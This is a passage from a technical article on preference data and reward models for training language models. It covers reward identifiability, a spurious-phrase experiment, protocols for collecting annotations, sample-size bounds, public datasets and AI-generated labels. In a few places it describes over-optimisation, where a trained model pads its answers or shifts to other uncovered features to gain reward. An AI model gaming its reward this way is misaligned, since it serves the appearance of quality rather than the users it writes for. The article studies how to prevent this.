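- the data come from several environments that differ only in the irrelevant factors, and differ enough to expose any dependence on them;
- the learned representation has the same distribution in every environment;
- the relevant factors contain nothing superfluous for predicting the reward, and the learned representation omits nothing needed.

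A second dataset could have the same spread of quality, but with the best answer the shortest. A has no extra words, B has 100 and C has 200. The reward with weights of 1 and 1 gave 4, 2 and 0 in the original data, but here it gives all three answers 2. The third condition rules this reward out because the distribution of rewards has changed. The true reward gives 4, 2 and 0 in both datasets.

Knowing that only irrelevant factors changed between the datasets resolves the ambiguity, but the choices themselves can't provide that knowledge. CausalRM's training loss does not use separate environments, so the theorem does not guarantee that the method finds the relevant factors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering these factors from ordinary preference data alone is, in general, an open problem.

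The CausalRM experiments are still encouraging. The phrase "Sure, here is the response:" was added to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses. On test pairs where the phrase appeared at random, a standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy and CausalRM lost 1.7. When the correct final answer to a mathematics problem was replaced with a wrong one, CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the standard model. The altered labels did not mark the phrase as irrelevant, so the gain came from the network's design. A design that discards a misleading phrase might also discard a real preference that is just as easy to detect.

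### Fresh comparisons from the current model

Over-optimisation shows the developer where more data would help. Once the trained model starts writing the padded response, annotators can compare it with A. The reward with weights of 1 and 1 predicts that they will choose A 27% of the time, but under the true reward they choose it 98% of the time. The observed rate, together with the earlier data, determines both weights.

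Razin and colleagues measured the benefit by replacing part of a public dataset with pairs that the language model had written just before reinforcement learning. Another reward model supplied all the labels.

| Share of prompts with fresh pairs | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on the public dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
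| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

A benchmark built from the public dataset would rank the first reward model highest. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this, accurate on old responses but not on those of the language model being trained, worked poorly for training and tended to cause over-optimisation. Keeping a quarter of the old pairs preserved most of the accuracy on both kinds of response.

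Comparisons go out of date as training changes what the model writes, so the developer has to keep collecting new ones. One round may not be enough because, as the length-penalty experiment suggests, preventing the model from gaining reward through one feature can lead it to use another that the comparisons don't cover.

### Choosing for the worst compatible reward

A developer who can't get more data can still account for the remaining ambiguity. Most methods pick one reward that fits the data and treat it as true. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead keep every reward that fits and choose the action whose largest possible loss across those rewards is smallest. They call this loss the *uninformativeness* of the data, and it measures how badly the data fall short for a particular use.

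In the two-feature example, suppose the developer wants to show a user one of three responses: A, the shortened A, or the padded C. If 100 extra words are worth between 0 and 0.8 points, A is at least as good as the other two under every compatible reward. The uninformativeness is therefore zero, even though the weights are still unknown.

If 100 words could be worth up to 2 points, the padded C might be worth 10. Showing A could then lose 6 points relative to the best choice, while showing the padded C could lose 4. The developer can minimise the worst-case expected loss, at 2.4 points, by showing the padded C 60% of the time and A otherwise. Under a different cautious rule, maximising the guaranteed improvement over C, the developer would always show A, which is 4 points better than C under every compatible reward. The robust choice therefore depends on which cautious rule the developer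 uses, and heavily on which extreme rewards the developer is willing to exclude.

Lazzati and Metelli note that some problems have no acceptable robust solution without more feedback. Their algorithm only estimates how much better one policy is than another, and they tested it in a single small experiment. For a language model, even describing the set of compatible rewards would be hard, because it includes every way a network could score text unlike anything the annotators saw.

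## What data would justify relying on an inferred reward?

Developers who can't collect more data can fall back on guarding against every reward compatible with the data they have. Others must decide what to collect and when they have enough. No single rate of agreement between annotators could establish that the data justify relying on an inferred reward, though dataset papers usually report this rate as evidence of quality.

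If all annotators always choose response A over response B, the data are ideal for a system that shows users the better of the two, unless the annotators share a bias. But the data can't be used to measure the reward gap, because no finite gap fits them. An even split can be harmless, because the inferred gap of zero is correct if the two responses are equally good.

Discarding contested pairs raises agreement but distorts the gaps between inferred rewards. Suppose three annotators with the same reward judge each pair, and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. The odds of response A being preferred to response B rise from 7.39 to 7.39³, or 403, and the inferred gap triples from 2 to 6. A majority vote instead turns a gap of 2 into 3.2 and a gap of 4 into 6.9. Both methods preserve the order of the responses, so whether the distortion matters depends on how the developer uses the reward.

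### What each use requires

The table lists common uses of an inferred reward and the data each one needs, as shown in earlier sections. Every use also needs comparisons of responses like those the trained model will write.

| Use | What the reward must get right | Data required | Assumption that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the best of several responses | Order within a prompt | Direct comparisons of such responses | People choose the better response more than half the time |
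| Train a model with a KL penalty | Relative size of the gaps | Three or more responses per prompt, with all pairs compared | One link function and one noise level hold for all prompts |
| Find prompts that the model answers badly | Differences between prompts | Comparisons of answers to different prompts | People judge these answers on one scale |
| Withhold unacceptable responses | A zero point | Separate judgments of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" | The standard stays the same across prompts |
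| Serve a population with one model | The average reward | Choices among three or more responses, or response times | People's rewards share a unit, and the method's own conditions hold |
| Adapt to groups or individuals | The distribution of rewards | Many choices per identified annotator, with repeats and abstentions | A person's tastes carry over from one prompt to another |
| Correct annotators' mistakes | The difference between what people choose and what is better | Cases with known answers | People make the same mistakes when nobody knows the answer |

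### A collection protocol

A developer who wants to keep most of these uses open could collect data as follows:

- Give each annotator a pseudonymous identifier, and record the session and time of every label.
- Randomise the order of the responses and record it.
- Ask for the best of three or four responses on some prompts, and for all the pairwise comparisons on others.
- Link some prompts by having annotators compare answers to different ones.
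- Offer separate options for "equally good", "I can't judge" and "each is better in a different way".
- Have the same people judge a random sample of comparisons again in a later session.
- Mix in cases with known answers.
- Keep every raw label, including those that a filter later removes.

Recording the order of the responses matters because people may favour whichever they see first. Suppose the true gap between A and B is 2 points and being shown first adds 0.5. The gap then appears as 2.5 when A comes first and 1.5 when B does. A developer who always put A first would infer 2.5. One who randomised the order without recording it would infer about 1.9, while one who recorded it could average the two separate estimates and get exactly 2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* checks for this bias by averaging its grades, which run from −3 for the first response to 3 for the second. The average is −0.003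 overall and −0.128 for code, a slight lean towards the first response. These figures suggest that the average annotator has little order bias, though annotators with opposite biases could cancel each other out.

An annotator may judge differently from one session to the next if working conditions change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing datasets for such shifts, which requires knowing who gave each label and when.

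Even if the comparisons are connected, the responses must also differ enough, because a choice between two responses that share a feature reveals nothing about that feature's value. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured the lack of variety in model responses in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by asking 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses that expressed different values. People's choices varied widely, but the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of their preferences. When the models independently wrote four responses to a prompt, only 15% of the sets of four included one that reflected traditional values.

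Asking one model to write four responses at once, representing diverse values, raised the share to 60%. Fine-tuning on choices among ordinary responses had barely moved models towards a chosen set of values, with win rates close to chance. Fine-tuning on choices among the diverse responses raised the win rates to around 70% to 90%. The same GPT-4o judge chose the preferred responses and scored the trained models, so the experiment shows that variety in the responses makes preferences learnable, but it doesn't show that the judge interprets values as people do.

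Known-answer checks can reject careful annotators if the "known" answers are matters of taste. Before labelling pairs of images to train the scoring model in *HPSv3* (2025), annotators had to match professional artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Someone guessing would pass only 0.6% of the time, but someone who agrees with the artists 80% of the time, roughly as often as the artists agreed with each other, would still fail 37% of the time, so the test selects for shared taste as well as care. Questions with factual answers are safer for finding errors, because a wrong answer can't be a legitimate preference.

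### How many labels are enough?

Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many labels a developer needs to decide what to do about disagreement on a comparison. If the share of people without a preference, α, is above some threshold, the developer asks further questions. If α is low but lasting disagreement, τ, is above its own threshold, the developer personalises. Otherwise, the developer treats the disagreement as noise. Let Γ be the smallest distance between either quantity and its threshold, Q the number of comparisons, and δ the acceptable chance of any wrong decision. These numbers per comparison are sufficient:

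repeat pairs ≥ (32 / Γ²) × log(6Q / δ)

single labels ≥ (128 / Γ²) × log(6Q / δ)

labels with an abstain option ≥ (2 / Γ²) × log(6Q / δ)

For one comparison, a margin Γ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the logarithm is log(120), or 4.79. The developer needs about 15,300 repeat pairs, 61,300 single labels and 960 labels with an abstain option. Each repeat pair takes two judgments, so the total is nearly 93,000 judgments of the same two responses.

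These are worst-case bounds from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded data and is therefore loose for most. By the usual normal approximation, 700 repeat pairs and 700 single labels are enough to estimate τ to within 0.1 at least 95% of the time, and 96 labels with an abstain option are enough to do the same for α. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 single labels with at most 64 repeat pairs and 64 abstention labels per comparison, and report that the combination reliably led to the right action. At an even split, though, about 15% of their low-disagreement cases would still look like lasting disagreement with 64 repeat pairs.

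Having even 700 people judge every pair twice is impractical for a dataset with tens of thousands of pairs. Developers therefore have to pool comparisons, but the obvious way of doing so fails because it can make complete agreement look like disagreement. Suppose everyone agrees that the first response is better in half the comparisons and the second is better in the other half. Across the pool, the first response wins half the time, and each person always repeats their choice when shown the same pair again. Two equal camps with fixed, opposing preferences would produce the same results.

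The developer can avoid this by measuring disagreement within each comparison before averaging. One annotator judges a comparison twice and another judges it once. The rate at which the two annotators disagree, minus the rate at which the first contradicts themselves, is τ/2 on average. With about 600 comparisons chosen at random from the whole dataset, which take 1,800 judgments, the estimate of average lasting disagreement is within 0.1 of the truth 95% of the time.

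However, the developer learns only an average. An average τ of 0.1 could mean that people's tastes differ slightly on every comparison, or that people split into two fixed, equal camps on one comparison in ten and do not differ in taste on the rest. A developer who acts on a particular comparison must therefore assume that it resembles the others in its group. This assumption is more plausible for smaller groups, such as medical questions or requests for poems, but each group needs its own 600 comparisons.

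### How do public datasets measure up?

Six public datasets show how far current practice is from the protocol. The newest, Arena Webdev Preferences, comes from *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) and contains users' votes on pairs of websites built by AI agents. Community Alignment is the dataset Zhang and colleagues built with their diverse responses. In the table, a choice among several responses counts as one comparison.

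| Dataset | Comparisons | People per comparison | Responses shown | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early data) | 169,352 | 1 | 2 | Preferred response |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1 | Up to 4 | Score out of 100 for each |
| MultiPref | About 10,000 | 4 | 2 | Graded preference or tie |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 3 to 5 | 2 | Six grades, or "neither is valid" |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 4 | Best response |
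| Arena Webdev Preferences | 6,858 | 1 | 2 | Vote, with ties removed |

All six datasets can help to rank responses to the same prompt. Community Alignment is best suited to studying how preferences differ between people. It links labels to 3,603 annotators, who made a median of 67 choices each, compared with 19 in PRISM. Written reasons accompany 44% of its choices. HH-RLHF does not identify annotators, so it cannot separate one person's inconsistency from differences between people. Only PRISM provides evidence about differences between prompts, because its annotators score each response separately, but their scores for identical content sometimes varied widely.

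Ties are common where annotators can report them. *ResponseRank* (2025) counts 26% of MultiPref's annotations as ties and, as is usual, excludes them from training and testing. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about agents that handle personal information, annotators can choose "Unsure/Flag for Review", which at least separates doubt from a mild preference.

HelpSteer3-Preference discards some of the annotations it collects. Its developers drop a pair if any annotator says that neither response is valid. They also keep only the three grades that agree most, and drop the pair if those three differ by more than two steps. If five annotators tossed coins to choose between "Response 1 is better" and "Response 2 is better", at least three would match, so the three labels kept would always agree perfectly. With three or four annotators, the labels kept would also agree perfectly, because the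 rules would drop every pair without three matching labels. The dataset's kappa of 0.89 is therefore weak evidence that its annotators were reliable, although they may well have been.

Repeat labels, where the same person judges the same output twice, are the largest gap in existing preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used datasets rarely include such labels.

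### Disclosure and official rules

Developers could also say more about the data they already have. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices behind such a dataset, including who the annotators are and how their conflicting judgments are combined, and finds that technical reports often justify them only partly or not at all.

The ICML 2026 position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a four-item disclosure standard for work that aims to represent diverse preferences:

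- which subgroups the annotators belong to, and in what proportions;
- what the model infers about preferences within each subgroup, with the remaining uncertainty;
- how much the data leave undetermined;
- how far the results change under different assumptions about the mix of subgroups.

For a comparison that A wins 88% of the time, the third item might give a range of 0 to 24% for the share of responses with no preference behind them. The fourth would show when a model had found two camps only because its developer had assumed two. The standard is good for its purpose, but a dataset could meet it even if its creators did not disclose how many labels a filter had removed. Reporting agreement before and after filtering would take no extra effort and would have exposed the coin-tossing problem.

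Official rules cover preference data only in part. Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets quality criteria for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. It explicitly covers annotation and labelling, and requires providers to state what they assume the data measure and to look for biases and gaps. Preference data used in DPO adjust the language model's parameters directly, so they seem to fall within the Act's definition of training data. Data used to train a separate reward model affect the language model less directly, but excluding them would defeat the purpose of the rule. However, using RLHF does not by itself make an ordinary chatbot high-risk. Providers of general-purpose models have a lighter duty to document where their data came from and how they curated them.

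Article 10 also requires data to be, as far as possible, free of errors. This requirement is hard to apply to preference data, because a provider who deleted every choice of B over A as an error would also delete the evidence that the reward gap is 2. ISO/IEC 5259, a voluntary series of standards on data quality for machine learning, gives guidance on labelling that a developer could apply to preferences, but such general guidance can't determine which label is correct when people's tastes differ.

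### Does cleaning the data help?

Recent experiments suggest that careful selection helps more than quantity. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and curated them using both human and AI judgment. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the initial model, while adding curated pairs kept improving it. About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version's total, were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

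They then tested what made the difference, using the first round of curation and average scores on reward-model benchmarks. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, while human curation added 2.3. Annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses improved the starting model by 0.4 points. Guidelines for each comparison raised the gain to 1.1, and the full protocol, in which annotators also searched the web and used AI tools to check facts and code, raised it to 3.2. Each method used a different subset of data, and the subsets themselves differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 may therefore come from the choice of subset, but the gain of 3.2 is much larger than that variation.

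Much of this improvement probably came from catching factual mistakes, but the final model also correctly predicted 77.3% of real users' votes, compared with at most 64.2% for earlier standard reward models.

Liu and colleagues also took the 14 million pairs that curation had rejected, reversed their labels and added them to the training data. The average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. But the pipeline had rejected these pairs largely because their labels contradicted its own models' predictions, so reversing a label in effect replaced it with those predictions. The higher score therefore doesn't prove that the original labels were wrong.

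In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied five open datasets for DPO. In four of them, an independent reward model's rankings matched only 70% to 80% of the recorded preferences. The researchers interpret the mismatches as a sign of misaligned labels. Some surely are, but annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model would contradict even the true reward at a similar rate, so the mismatches alone don't show a problem with the data.

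UltraMix, the researchers' selection from the five datasets, was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and still produced better models. Average scores on 14 benchmarks rose from 54.0 to 56.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 59.6 to 62.1 for Qwen-2.5-7B. An earlier version, which selected pairs only by prompt quality and reward, did worse than the best single dataset on code and instruction following. That filter had changed the mix of prompts, cutting the share of information-seeking ones from 49% to 29%, and the researchers had to put some of the lower-rated prompts back.

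Both projects measured whether models rank responses correctly or solve benchmark problems. Neither tested the size of the reward gaps, and filtering out contradictory labels probably inflates them. Such filtering suits a developer who wants to pick the best response, but one who needs the size of the gaps should estimate it from the raw labels of a random sample.

### What AI-generated labels change

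AI labels remove most of the practical limits on collecting comparisons. A language model can compare every pair of responses to a prompt and link thousands of prompts, without fatigue affecting its labels. Its labels also tend to agree with those of other models. *TaP* (2025) tested 300 prompts and found that human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, while language models did so more than 90% of the time. Agreement between people and models was about 80%, with a high of 90.3%.

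Even unlimited AI labels, though, identify only the labelling model's reward. Its mistakes don't reveal how strongly people feel, because the developer controls how random its answers are. With the randomness turned off, it gives the same answer every time, so the reward gap has no finite value. The model can be asked for a probability instead, but that probability may need calibrating, which requires a trusted set of labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* had to recalibrate the probabilities from open preference models, which can be overconfident.

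Agreement among models may also reflect shared biases. HelpSteer3-Preference avoided GPT-4 labels partly because GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. Repeated labels from a model with this bias would look consistent despite the bias.

A small random sample of human labels can correct the bias on average:

corrected rate = AI rate on all comparisons + (human rate − AI rate) on the sample

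Suppose AI labels favour a new language model over an old one in 60% of 100,000 comparisons. People judge a random 400 of these and favour the new model in 52%, while the AI labels favour it in 61% of the same 400. The corrected rate is 60 + (52 − 61), or 51%. If people and AI agree on 90% of comparisons, this estimate is about as precise as one from 1,000 human labels alone. The correction works however biased the AI labels are, as long as the sample is random and the human labels measure the right thing. It recovers only an average across annotators, and a group that makes up 2% of them would supply only about eight of the 400 labels.

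*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies a correction of this kind to training, after directing human effort towards preferences that the AI labels capture poorly. Compared with using uncorrected AI labels, the correction made little difference on average but helped where predictions served people worst. A developer who checked only the average would have missed the benefit of the human labels.

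Human labels can do this job only if they are independent of the AI's labels. PrivacyAlign handles this well by showing annotators an AI-written comparison of the two responses only after they have submitted their own preference and explanation.

### Objections

The most practical objection is cost. HelpSteer3-Preference already has at least three people judge each of 40,476 pairs, so having one person per pair repeat the judgment on 600 pairs would add 0.5% to the number of labels. Separate estimates for ten kinds of task would add 5%. If a judgment takes five minutes, 600 repeats take 50 hours, or $1,400 to $4,500 at the hourly rates that Community Alignment paid. Comparisons across prompts cost more, as do fact-checked labels. But the gains from fact-checking in Skywork-Reward-V2 suggest that a developer with a fixed budget might do better with fewer, more careful labels.

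A more serious worry is that quality control will remove minority views. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes how pooling turns several acceptable responses into a single target, and filters can make this worse. Suppose 12% of people firmly prefer B and five annotators judge each pair. If the developer keeps the three labels that agree most, B wins only when at least three of the five annotators belong to the minority, which happens 1.4% of the time. The inferred reward gap between A and B then grows from 2 to 4.2.

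Developers can reduce this risk by never removing a label just because other people disagree with it. Failed factual checks and contradictions in a person's own repeat labels are better reasons to remove labels, but they aren't neutral either. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators also judged prompts to be less harmful, so removing them shifted the verdicts. Publishing the raw labels lets others see how much a filter changed.

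Current pipelines mostly work well enough for ranking responses. Skywork-Reward-V2 used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with no repeats or abstentions, and led seven benchmarks. None of the curation experiments tested whether the full protocol would produce a better model.

Benchmarks test only part of a reward model's ability to rank answers. Liu and colleagues found that when reward models improved from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, their scores on newer benchmarks did not consistently rise. These benchmarks also do not measure the features of the reward that a developer relies on when training on the size of the gaps between rewards, setting a threshold for unacceptable answers, or claiming that the reward represents a population's preferences.
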